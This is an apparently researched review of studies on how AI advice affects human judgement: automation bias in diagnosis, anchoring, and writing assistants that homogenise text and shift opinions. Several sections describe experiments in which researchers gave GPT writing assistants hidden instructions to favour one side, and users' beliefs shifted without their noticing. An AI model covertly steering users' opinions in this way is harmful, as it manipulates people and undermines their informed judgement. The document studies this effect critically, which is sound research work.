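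In these studies, the AI gave a realistic mix of suggestions, few of which were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial, instead added serious errors deliberately. It tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three of the cases contained the added errors.

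Doctors given unaltered chatbot recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The doctors could ignore the chatbot, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% consulted it, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

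However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be help that the second group never received rather than harm that group suffered. A separate experiment suggests that harm also explains part of the gap. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that 223 health professionals who received wrong AI advice in a simulated diagnosis did significantly worse than they had unaided.

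Another recent study is harder to interpret. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that after a misleading answer from a language model, doctors' second attempts at a diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse. An unchanged answer may mean that the doctor sensibly ignored the model, so the combined outcome is a poor measure of harm. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is also extremely wide, running from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

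### What expertise protects against

More experienced people tend to follow AI less. In the pathology experiment, which grouped participants into four bands from under 5 years' experience to over 15, participants moved 0.06 less towards the AI with each higher band, on a scale from 0 to 1. But if experts follow all advice less, they also miss out on good advice, as the tutors did. Expertise is more useful if it helps people resist wrong advice in particular.

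The clearest evidence that a wrong suggestion can overturn a sound judgement comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

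| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced readers gave the right rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced. They were therefore telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just distrusting them all. Even so, they rated more than 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and fewer than half when it was wrong.

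The tutors were no better than crowd workers at judging praise without AI, so they had no extra knowledge to help them spot its errors. Most were the age of students, with an average age of 22. Their training seems to have made them less willing to defer to the AI, but no better at judging when they should. Skill at the particular judgement protects people, and a job title is a poor measure of that skill.

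It is less clear whether learning about AI helps. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores substantially. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course. Their training may have taught them that chatbots make mistakes, but to catch a particular mistake a doctor also has to know, or look up, the right diagnosis.

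### Whether people stay biased after working with a biased AI

A wrong suggestion could also do harm beyond the case it concerns. If an AI consistently overestimates tumour cells, a pathologist who uses it for a month may begin to overestimate them without it. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested for this kind of spillover in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

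In the first experiment, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an AI on these slightly biased answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The answers were also inconsistent, and an AI that can't find a reliable pattern in such data can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer.

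New participants then judged 300 sets. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. The researchers focused mainly on the answers people gave before seeing the AI's. The share of these initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

Three other groups did the same task with a different source of answers, or a false description of it.

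| Actual source | What participants were told | Changed their answer when it disagreed | "More sad" before seeing it, first and last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant change |

Both the AI's larger bias and the label "AI" contributed to the drift. The label alone doubled or tripled the rate at which people gave up their own answer, even though the answers they saw came from the same source. This supports Shaw and Nave's claim that people defer more to machines than to other people. But participants may reasonably have expected an AI trained for the task to be better at it than a stranger.

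In the second experiment, people watched moving dots and estimated what percentage moved to the right. One algorithm was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made errors of the same average size in both directions. After 30 trials with the algorithm that overestimated, people's own estimates were about 2 points too high relative to their starting level. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with this algorithm for five blocks, and their estimates were about 5 points too high on average, at most a fifth of the algorithm's bias. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and the improvement was larger when it was the only algorithm they worked with.

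So the same process can teach people to judge well or badly, depending on the AI, and they may not notice which is happening. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had changed their estimates by similar amounts.

These drifts appeared while people were still seeing the AI's answer after every trial. The third experiment comes closer to testing whether the effect lasts once people stop seeing AI output. Participants looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw images of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, with no AI images present, they chose a white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group who saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. However, the question has no correct answer, and some participants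 may have guessed what the experiment was about.

Participants took that second test right after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot say that researchers still need to find out how long the effects last. The experiments therefore show that people pick up an AI's bias, but not that they keep it. The participants also never learned the right answers, whereas pathologists sometimes get later test results that could correct a drift in their judgement.

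Von Felten and colleagues found a similar interaction in their study of colds, influenza and dengue fever. They trained one AI on data with far too many dengue cases. It made participants worse at judging when to rely on it and reinforced their tendency to overlook how rare dengue is. An AI trained on balanced data helped participants judge better over time.

### Who should judge first

In Glickman and Sharot's first two experiments, people always answered before seeing the AI's answer, but their answers still drifted. Judging first therefore doesn't necessarily protect later answers, even if it protects the current one. Testing whether it protects the current one is one of the best ways to tell anchoring from advice-taking.

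Suppose a pathologist's own estimate would be 40%, the AI's is 70%, and the two deserve equal weight. A pathologist who only weighs the evidence should finish at 55% whether they see the AI's estimate before or after making their own, because the evidence is the same. But if the first number has extra influence, the order will matter. A pathologist who sees the AI's estimate first might finish at 60%, and one who judges first might finish at 50%.

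However, a gap between the two orders does not show which order causes the error. People who have given an answer may defend it, perhaps to appear consistent or because they can recall their own reasons better than the AI's. In that case, the pathologist who sees the AI first finishes at a sensible 55%, and the one who judges first stays stuck at 50%. Under either explanation, people who judge first will follow the AI less. If seeing the AI first anchors people, judging first should prevent mistaken switches while preventing few correct ones, but if judging first makes people stubborn, they should reject good advice as well as bad.

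Fogliato and colleagues raised the question for medical imaging in *Who Goes First?* (2022), and early work in radiology found that the AI's findings influenced radiologists more when they saw them before making their own assessment. The best recent test, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, points the other way on accuracy. It gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary medical references, then consulted the AI.

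Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the AI. The difference between the groups could be chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Among the doctors who judged first, consulting the AI sometimes overturned a better answer on the diagnosis and next steps, lowering the score in 12 cases, but it raised the score in 52 and left it the same in 83.

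This result is only weak evidence that people defend their first answer. The AI alone scored 87%, so any arrangement that made doctors follow it more would generally have raised their scores. Nobody planted errors in its advice. With a worse AI, the group who judged first might well have scored higher than the other group.

The two groups also received different advice. Doctors who judged first had to paste their answers into the chat with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor learns less from an AI that repeats their diagnoses, and may also become more confident in a mistake. Software could avoid this by generating the AI's analysis before the AI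 receives the doctor's answer, and showing it to the doctor afterwards.

Across the four studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians kept a wrong first answer about twice as often as they corrected it. This looks like they were defending their first answer, but they all judged before seeing the AI's answer. They may have kept their answers because they had already given them, or because they trusted their own skill and would have ignored the AI even if they had seen its answer first.

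The pathology experiment hints that people are more reluctant to change an answer they have recently committed to. After two weeks, the experts probably remembered few of their 20 estimates, so they had little to defend. The AI's apparent weight was 0.44, higher than the 0.30 typical of experiments in which people revise an answer they have just given. However, the problems with the regression make this comparison unreliable.

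*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants make a series of forecasts inspired by aviation. It varies the order and gives some participants accuracy warnings, but has no results yet. To separate the two readings fully, researchers would need two further conditions. In one, people would form an estimate in their heads before seeing the AI's. If they followed the AI more than people who had written their estimate down, commitment would be part of the explanation. In the other, some of the AI's figures would be random and participants would know it, so any shift towards those figures would be anchoring.

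## Whether suggestions and drafts change what people write

AI suggestions may change a text's wording, its structure (which points appear and in what order), its tone (how positive or negative it sounds) or the position it argues. Each can change without the others. For example, a writer can borrow an AI's phrase to argue against the AI's position, or reach the same conclusion as the AI in different words.

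### How researchers measure influence on a text

Jaccard similarity is a simple measure of how much wording two texts share. It is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Suppose an AI comments on a story, "Bob showed admirable loyalty, but his hope was misguided." A student who has read the comment writes, "Bob showed great loyalty, but his hope was foolish." The sentences share seven words (Bob, showed, loyalty, but, his, hope, was) out of eleven, so the similarity is 7/11, or about 0.64.

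Another student, who never saw the comment, writes, "Bob was loyal, but his trust was foolish." This sentence shares four words out of twelve with the AI's, a similarity of 0.33, simply because both are in English and about Bob. Only the difference of about 0.3 between the two students' scores could be due to the AI, and establishing even that would require groups of students, since people write differently. The measure also treats "loyal" and "loyalty" as unrelated words, so it gives the second student a low score even though that student agrees with the AI entirely.

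Other measures compare more than exact words. One reduces each word to its dictionary form and labels it as a noun, verb and so on, so that "waited" and "waits" both become the verb "wait". It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two texts, which is 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. It ignores the order of the sentences, so although researchers use it to assess structure, it is closer to a second measure of wording. To compare meaning, researchers use a language model to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. Software compares tone by labelling sentences as positive, negative or neutral and checking whether the labels match.

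Human judges are more reliable for identifying which position a text argues. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw inline suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to favour one side. Five hundred judges then labelled the 9,223 sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judged the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time.

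People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Whether their own opinions also changed is a separate question. Haste explains only part of the effect on their writing. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant moved the average position by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

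### Two tasks on one short story

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured several kinds of influence at once. Participants read O. Henry's "After Twenty Years", in which Bob travels a thousand miles to keep an appointment made 20 years earlier with his friend Jimmy, now a policeman, who realises that Bob is a wanted man. In the analysis task, participants judged whether Bob had been wise to wait for his friend. In the creative task, they rewrote the final scene from Jimmy's point of view. Everyone did both tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without, and the researchers varied the order. They recruited 54 people and excluded seven who had used other AI tools, leaving 47.

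For each task, the researchers compared every text with the same AI suggestion, whether or not the writer had seen it. The table shows the average similarity for texts written without and with the suggestion. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Similarity to the AI's text | Both tasks | Analysis task | Creative task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (Jaccard) | 0.093 / 0.108* | 0.104 / 0.128* | 0.082 / 0.087 |
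| "Structure" (terms and parts of speech) | 0.025 / 0.042* | 0.035 / 0.061* | 0.015 / 0.021 |
| Meaning (embeddings) | 0.642 / 0.676 | 0.670 / 0.707 | 0.615 / 0.643 |
| Tone | 0.040 / 0.092* | 0.070 / 0.147* | 0.011 / 0.036* |

The effect on wording was small. In the analysis task, seeing the suggestion raised similarity in wording from 0.104 to 0.128. For two texts that each contain 100 different words, that is a rise from about 19 shared words to about 23. The match in tone roughly doubled, though from a low level. Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory, and with twelve comparisons some could be significant by chance. The most convincing results are for tone overall and for wording and tone in the analysis task, all with p-values of 0.004 or less. Scores for meaning were high even among people who had not seen the suggestion, because everyone was writing about the same story.

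The suggestion seems to have had more influence in the analysis task, but the experiment can't show why, because the AI gave a complete answer for that task and only an outline for the creative one. Perhaps complete answers influence people more than outlines do, or people are easier to influence when they analyse a story than when they write one. Welzel and Vincent acknowledge this, but still suggest that outlines may leave writers more freedom. Researchers would need to test both kinds of help on both tasks to tell these explanations apart.

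The measures may also have missed much of the outline's influence. One of its five points was "Recognition", with a note to describe Jimmy's reaction on seeing Bob. A writer could follow all five points in order without repeating any of their words, and the participants' own accounts suggest that many did something like this. The published averages imply that 23 people saw the outline and 24 saw the complete answer. Of these, 22 said they had used the outline and 15 said they had used the complete answer.

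Of the 37 people who used a suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned wording. Twenty-eight of the 47 thought they would have written something different without it. People with AI took on average three minutes longer on the analysis and nearly five minutes longer on the scene, although both differences could be due to chance.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers how much they are taking from an AI. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and as they type, bars beside the draft show how similar it is to that text. The bars don't interrupt writers, unlike a rule that makes students justify what they accept. Four university students tried the editor while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One saw a bar jump after pasting in a passage and found this useful, and another tried to make the bars go down. A third concluded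 from the bars that there was room to rely on the AI more. With four people and no comparison group, the test shows only that writers may react to such feedback, and not always by using less AI text. A writer can also lower the measured similarity in wording by swapping in synonyms while keeping all the AI's ideas.

### Word and phrase suggestions before chatbots

Researchers found similar effects in phone keyboards before chatbots were common. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos trained a system on equal numbers of restaurant reviews with each star rating, but the phrases it suggested still tended to be positive. At the start of a sentence, people judged the system's phrase more positive than the reviewer's original words in 164 of 263 cases. There was no clear difference for single-word suggestions.

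The researchers then deliberately skewed the phrases and asked people to write reviews. Those who saw positively skewed phrases wrote more positive reviews than those who saw negatively skewed ones. But nobody wrote without suggestions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the positive phrases had made reviews more positive, the negative ones had made them more negative, or both.

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, added the missing baseline of writing without suggestions. Each of 109 people wrote captions for 12 images, with a keyboard that always showed three suggested words, showed them only when its predictions had high confidence, or never showed them. The researchers counted a word as predictable if the system would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, even when suggestions were switched off. This let them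 compare the captions regardless of how people had typed them.

Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the system had not predicted. For example, a writer might choose "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player". The captions also mentioned colours less often, according to Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write*. Suggestions increased typing speed, but helped fast typists less. Arnold's (2020) doctoral dissertation reports that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable.

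### How suggested ideas enter self-written sentences

A suggestion may affect writers even if they reject it. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then replayed each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. Many described starting to form a thought, pausing, and finding a finished sentence on the screen. They then considered whether they agreed with that sentence instead of working out what they thought themselves.

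Some participants accepted any sentence that didn't contradict their argument, because it was well written and judging it took less effort than writing one. They often changed a few words or added an example from their own lives, but kept the AI's point. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion but then wrote a reply to it, so it still determined what they wrote about. Participants felt in control because they could edit or delete anything, although they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

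The researchers also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. If someone had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their post were about four times higher. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times higher.

These odds don't isolate the suggestions' influence, because the assistant was continuing what people had already written. Someone who intended to discuss bullying would have typed something about it and then received suggestions on it. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness than people without an assistant, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about connecting with others around the world.

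On average, people accepted about 31% of their text from the assistant, but finished only 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, and the researchers estimate from the control group's pauses that this would have been 72 seconds if people had not stopped to consider them. People therefore probably used much of the time they saved to read the suggestions.

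### Whether texts become more alike

If many people use the same assistant, their writing may also become more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this with 60 Indian and 58 American participants in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). Each participant wrote three texts, about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking for two weeks' leave. About half of them saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. This group accepted only 12% of the suggestions, but the AI supplied an average of 53% of each Indian participant's text and 42% of each American's.

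The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country. The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat almost 7,000 pairs of texts as independent when only 118 people wrote them. The increase of 0.06 is also fairly modest, given how much of the text came from the same model.

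A second test measured how accurately software could identify a writer's country. On the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Thirty-six of the 65 people with AI were Indian, so always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The suggestions had therefore removed most of what distinguished the two groups' emails, which mentioned no national dishes or festivals. Correcting grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since grammatical errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

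Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI mainly made Indian writing more Western. Indian texts written with AI did move further towards unaided American texts than American texts written with AI moved towards unaided Indian ones. But the Indian participants also used more AI text, which could account for some of the difference. In one example, an Indian participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another writing with AI mentioned lights and gifts but not the goddess, and called the festival a time of "joyous celebrations". The AI's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi. No Indian participant writing without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, but it appeared in three of the 36 texts written with AI, which is too few to show that suggestions change what people say they like.

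Comparisons over time are harder to interpret. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that with the usual measure of similarity, a change in length can look like a change in content. With one common language model, cutting Reddit comments from 150 words to ten lowered their average similarity from 0.968 to 0.904. Answers on two technical question-and-answer sites appeared to become more alike after ChatGPT arrived, but they had also become longer. The increase in similarity remained when the researchers replaced each answer with a random one of about the same length, so length alone could explain it.

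Experiments in which everyone writes at the same time, with or without AI, give safer evidence. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, texts written with and without AI were similar in length. Liu and Shu rechecked 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which a single AI-generated idea made people's stories better but more alike. The stories written with an AI idea were still more alike when similarity was measured with each of three language models. They were also 10% to 17% longer than the others, and in the one reported check that adjusted for length, the effect was smaller than in the original study and just missed statistical significance.

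It is less clear whether people's ideas are becoming more alike or only their wording. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that programs people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle became more alike in their literal wording, but found no sign that their approaches did. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study of 880,000 texts that also found more uniform writing with the same core content. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who wrote with the model InstructGPT produced less varied content as well as wording.

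The results may differ because people used AI differently. In an experiment, everyone gets the same assistant and the same question, often before they have thought about the question. Kaggle contestants may choose an approach first and use AI only to write the code. Comparisons over time can also miss real changes in ideas, because the embedding measures that Liu and Shu criticise can err in either direction.

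### Forms of writing help compared

*Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) compared writing without AI, with next-sentence suggestions and with next-paragraph suggestions. Paragraph suggestions markedly improved quality and productivity, while sentence suggestions made no significant difference to either. Together with the findings on tone, topics and position, this suggests that short suggestions can change what people write without improving it much, though these results come from different experiments with different tasks.

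More help may also make writing less satisfying. Agarwal and colleagues note that in earlier studies, suggestions often reduced writers' satisfaction and their sense of owning the text. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control, but a writer who is free to delete a sentence may still not feel that it is theirs. One participant rewrote the AI's sentences because using them unchanged felt like copying, but admitted that the ideas were the same. Rewording may restore a sense of ownership without reducing the AI's influence on the content.

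*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes a design in which writers type revisions themselves instead of accepting finished text. A writer who asks a chatbot to revise a passage gets an empty box and, at each step, three predicted words to choose from. In the paper's example, the writer chooses "presents" over "revolutionized" to avoid exaggeration. The design makes every choice visible, but Arnold and colleagues' caption study suggests that even single-word suggestions would make the revision's language more predictable.

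Doshi and Hauser's result suggests that an outline or a single idea from an AI can influence a writer's content, even though the writer still writes every sentence. In their study, one AI idea was enough to make stories more alike. A complete draft can influence the wording and tone as well. Welzel and Vincent didn't rate the quality of their participants' texts, so their results can't show whether this influence improved the texts. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most studies leave the person in charge and have the AI assist. Less research covers the opposite arrangement, in which the AI does most of the writing and a person contributes at one stage.

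Comments on a writer's own draft work differently because they leave the writer's text in place. None of the writing experiments described here tested them. The closest evidence comes from ExtendAI, the system that inserted comments into people's written investment plans. Such comments can add points or lead a writer to change position, but they don't supply text to copy. Some of the investors treated the comments mainly as confirmation, though, and writers may do the same.

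Writing a draft before seeing any AI text should reduce the AI's influence if the main problem is that suggestions arrive before people have formed their own ideas. It could also make the suggestions fit the writer better. In tests before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested Western things by default but Indian ones once the text mentioned something Indian. But people may accept more suggestions when they fit better. Participants accepted 9% of suggestions in the first third of a text and 16% in the last. The AI may also repeat mistakes in the draft, as the chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial tended to repeat doctors' diagnoses.

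None of these writing studies compared drafting first with seeing the AI's text first. A good test would have one group write a draft, read an AI version and then revise, while another group read the AI version before writing. A third group would write and revise drafts without AI, to show how much people change their texts anyway. The first drafts would also show what each person would have said without AI.

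### When adopting a phrase becomes over-reliance

Writers often want to replace their own phrase with a better one. One person told Bhat and colleagues that they would have put a point differently but accepted the AI's version because they liked it. People do the same with a colleague's edits or a phrase from a book. Someone writing in a second language may especially welcome the help. Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian participants used a more varied vocabulary with AI, at about the level of the American participants. The researchers count this as a loss of difference between the two cultures, but some of the writers might well call it an improvement.

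For this reason, Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and keep "over-reliance" for cases where adoption does harm. They suggest that adoption becomes a concern when writers don't realise how much the AI has shaped their text, when using its text defeats the purpose of the task, or when the result misrepresents what the writer thinks.

Lack of awareness is too broad a test on its own. Few people know where they picked up their favourite expressions, and this usually does no harm. The second situation is clearer. If a teacher sets an essay to find out how a student reasons, an excellent argument from an AI defeats the purpose even if every sentence is true. The third is closest to over-reliance in decisions. A sentence can be wrong for a particular writer if it states something the writer doesn't believe or has no grounds to say. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants rejected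 a suggestion because they had no personal experience of what it described. Two others began pressing the tab key without reading to the end of the sentence, so they could not have caught such a mistake.

The participant who had planned to praise social media and then accepted criticisms of it is a harder case. If the criticisms were convincing, the participant was simply taking advice. If the participant still thought the benefits mattered more, the post misrepresented that view even though each sentence was true. Researchers can't tell which happened from the text alone, but they could ask writers to list their main points beforehand, then show them the finished post a few days later and ask whether it says what they think.

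Texts can also become too alike even when no individual relies too much on AI. Each of Doshi and Hauser's writers had good reason to use an idea that improved their story, but the collection as a whole was less varied. More careful writers wouldn't solve this, because a writer can't tell from one story that many others resemble it. Giving people different assistants might help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment that compares writing without AI, with one general assistant, and with two assistants that have different roles. The researchers expect that several assistants could expose writers to more varied ideas, but warn that they could also be more distracting.

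## Whether writing with suggestions changes what people believe

A writer who accepts an AI's sentences can produce a text that leans further towards the AI's position than the writer does, but can still revise or delete it. A change in the writer's own opinion would matter more, because it could influence later conversations and votes that don't involve AI. To detect such a change, researchers have to ask writers what they think as well as read what they wrote.

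### The first test

Jakesch and colleagues ran an experiment with writing assistants that favoured or criticised social media. After writing their posts, the 1,506 participants answered survey questions, including whether social media is good for society.

The assistants changed opinions less than half as much as they changed the posts. The 500 judges' ratings of posts written with each assistant differed from their ratings of the control group's posts by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally vary). The survey answers differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. This net change of one person in ten suggests that many people argued the assistant's side without coming to agree with it.

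The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before writing, in case stating an opinion beforehand made people stick to it. Even these recalled opinions leaned towards the assistant's position, by 14% of a standard deviation. The groups may have differed slightly from the start, in which case the true effect on opinion is smaller than it looks. But with about 500 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. More likely, people's memory of their earlier opinion shifted along with the opinion itself, so they would not feel influenced because they would think they had always held that view.

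Few participants felt that the assistant had influenced them. About a third of those whose opinion it supported thought it had affected their argument, compared with a fifth of those whose opinion it contradicted. In the first group, 10% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% in the second.

Some participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. When asked what the study was about, 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Jakesch and colleagues don't think this threatens their result, but the possible effect is not negligible. About 65% of the control group did not say that social media is good. If 14% of a similar group guessed the purpose and all of them gave the favourable answer, that alone would add about 9 percentage points (0.14 × 65), compared with the observed shift of 10. It is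 very unlikely that all of them did, but an analysis without them would be more convincing.

### A larger study with opinions measured beforehand

Four of the same researchers joined Williams-Ceci and Kadoma for a second study, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

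In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote alone. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 meaning "not sure". People who had seen the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone. An average shifts by half a point if half of the group moves one full step, for example from 3 to 4. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions shifted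 too.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. Someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a suggested continuation saying that it should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw the AI's suggestions moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while the control group's opinions did not change.

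This answers the doubt about whether the groups in the 2023 experiment had differed from the start, and extends the finding to subjects on which many people have firmer opinions than they do about social media. Participants were again mostly unaware of the influence. Science News reports that roughly three quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had affected their thinking.

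### Explanations for the change

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not show why opinions changed. She listed three possible explanations, all from older research on how people's opinions follow what they have said or written.

The first explanation is that people change their opinion to ease cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. Suppose a teacher who dislikes standardised tests has just written that they are fair. The teacher can't undo that, but can feel better by deciding that tests are fairer than they seemed. Williams-Ceci describes people consciously adjusting the attitude they report to match their text. If that is all that happens, the survey answer may change while the belief behind it stays the same.

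The second candidate is self-perception, which involves no discomfort. People with no firm opinion may infer what they think from what they have done. A parent who has never thought much about testing might reread three paragraphs they wrote in its favour and conclude, "I suppose I support it."

The third explanation is biased scanning. The suggestions bring arguments for one side to mind, and writers then recall these arguments most easily when they give their opinion in the survey. This resembles the selective-recall explanation of anchoring, in which a number brings to mind facts that fit it. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

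| Explanation | Who should change most | What should weaken the change |
|---|---|---|
| Easing dissonance | People who wrote against their own view and felt free not to | A reason to blame the assistant for the text |
| Inferring one's view from one's text | People without a firm opinion | Knowing which sentences came from the AI |
| Arguments made more available | People who considered the most suggestions | Time, or thinking of arguments for the other side |

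A simpler possible explanation is that the assistant's arguments persuaded people. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, because they would expect persuasion to build up gradually, and the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. But the posts are poor evidence of when their writers' opinions changed. A writer can accept a slanted first sentence without believing it and be persuaded by the fourth, and the survey measured opinion only once, at the end.

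The group who read a list provides better evidence. If the arguments alone had changed people's minds, reading them in a list should have worked about as well as seeing them while writing. However, a person can skim a list once and forget it, while inline suggestions come back at every pause and the writer has to decide what to do with each. A fairer comparison would show the arguments one at a time beside the essay, for as long as the inline suggestions were on screen, with no way to insert them. If opinions then changed as much as they did with inline suggestions, the chance to use the AI's words would not matter.

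It is normally sensible to change one's mind because of a good argument, but this can mislead people when someone else has chosen which arguments they see. Suppose a writer is shown five arguments against the death penalty and none for it. A writer who wrongly believes that nobody selected them could reasonably conclude that the better arguments are on that side. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, so many may have made this mistake.

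### How people who accepted nothing could still change

The shift among people who accepted no suggestions seems at first to support only the third explanation. They had read the AI's arguments, which could come to mind later. Their essays contained none of the AI's words, so they seemingly had no slanted text to feel uncomfortable about or draw conclusions from.

But a person can reject every suggestion and still write a slanted essay. Bhat and colleagues found that suggested topics also turn up more often in the text people type themselves. One person they interviewed said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Someone who puts such an idea in their own words has written a text that leans the AI's way, and both dissonance and self-perception can then change their beliefs. Self-perception might even have a stronger effect in this case, because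 the writer sees no borrowed sentences to discount. Another participant said they had not been influenced, because they had rejected some suggestions.

The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict for writers who argue against the AI's suggestions, as some of those Bhat and colleagues interviewed did. If opinions follow the text, these writers should keep their opinions or move further from the AI's position, because their essays lean away from it. If availability matters most, they could still move towards the AI's position after thinking about its arguments, although their own counterarguments would also come to mind. Researchers could test this by taking only people who accepted no suggestions and sorting their essays by position. If only those whose essays leaned towards the AI's position changed their opinions, the influence would appear to depend on the text.

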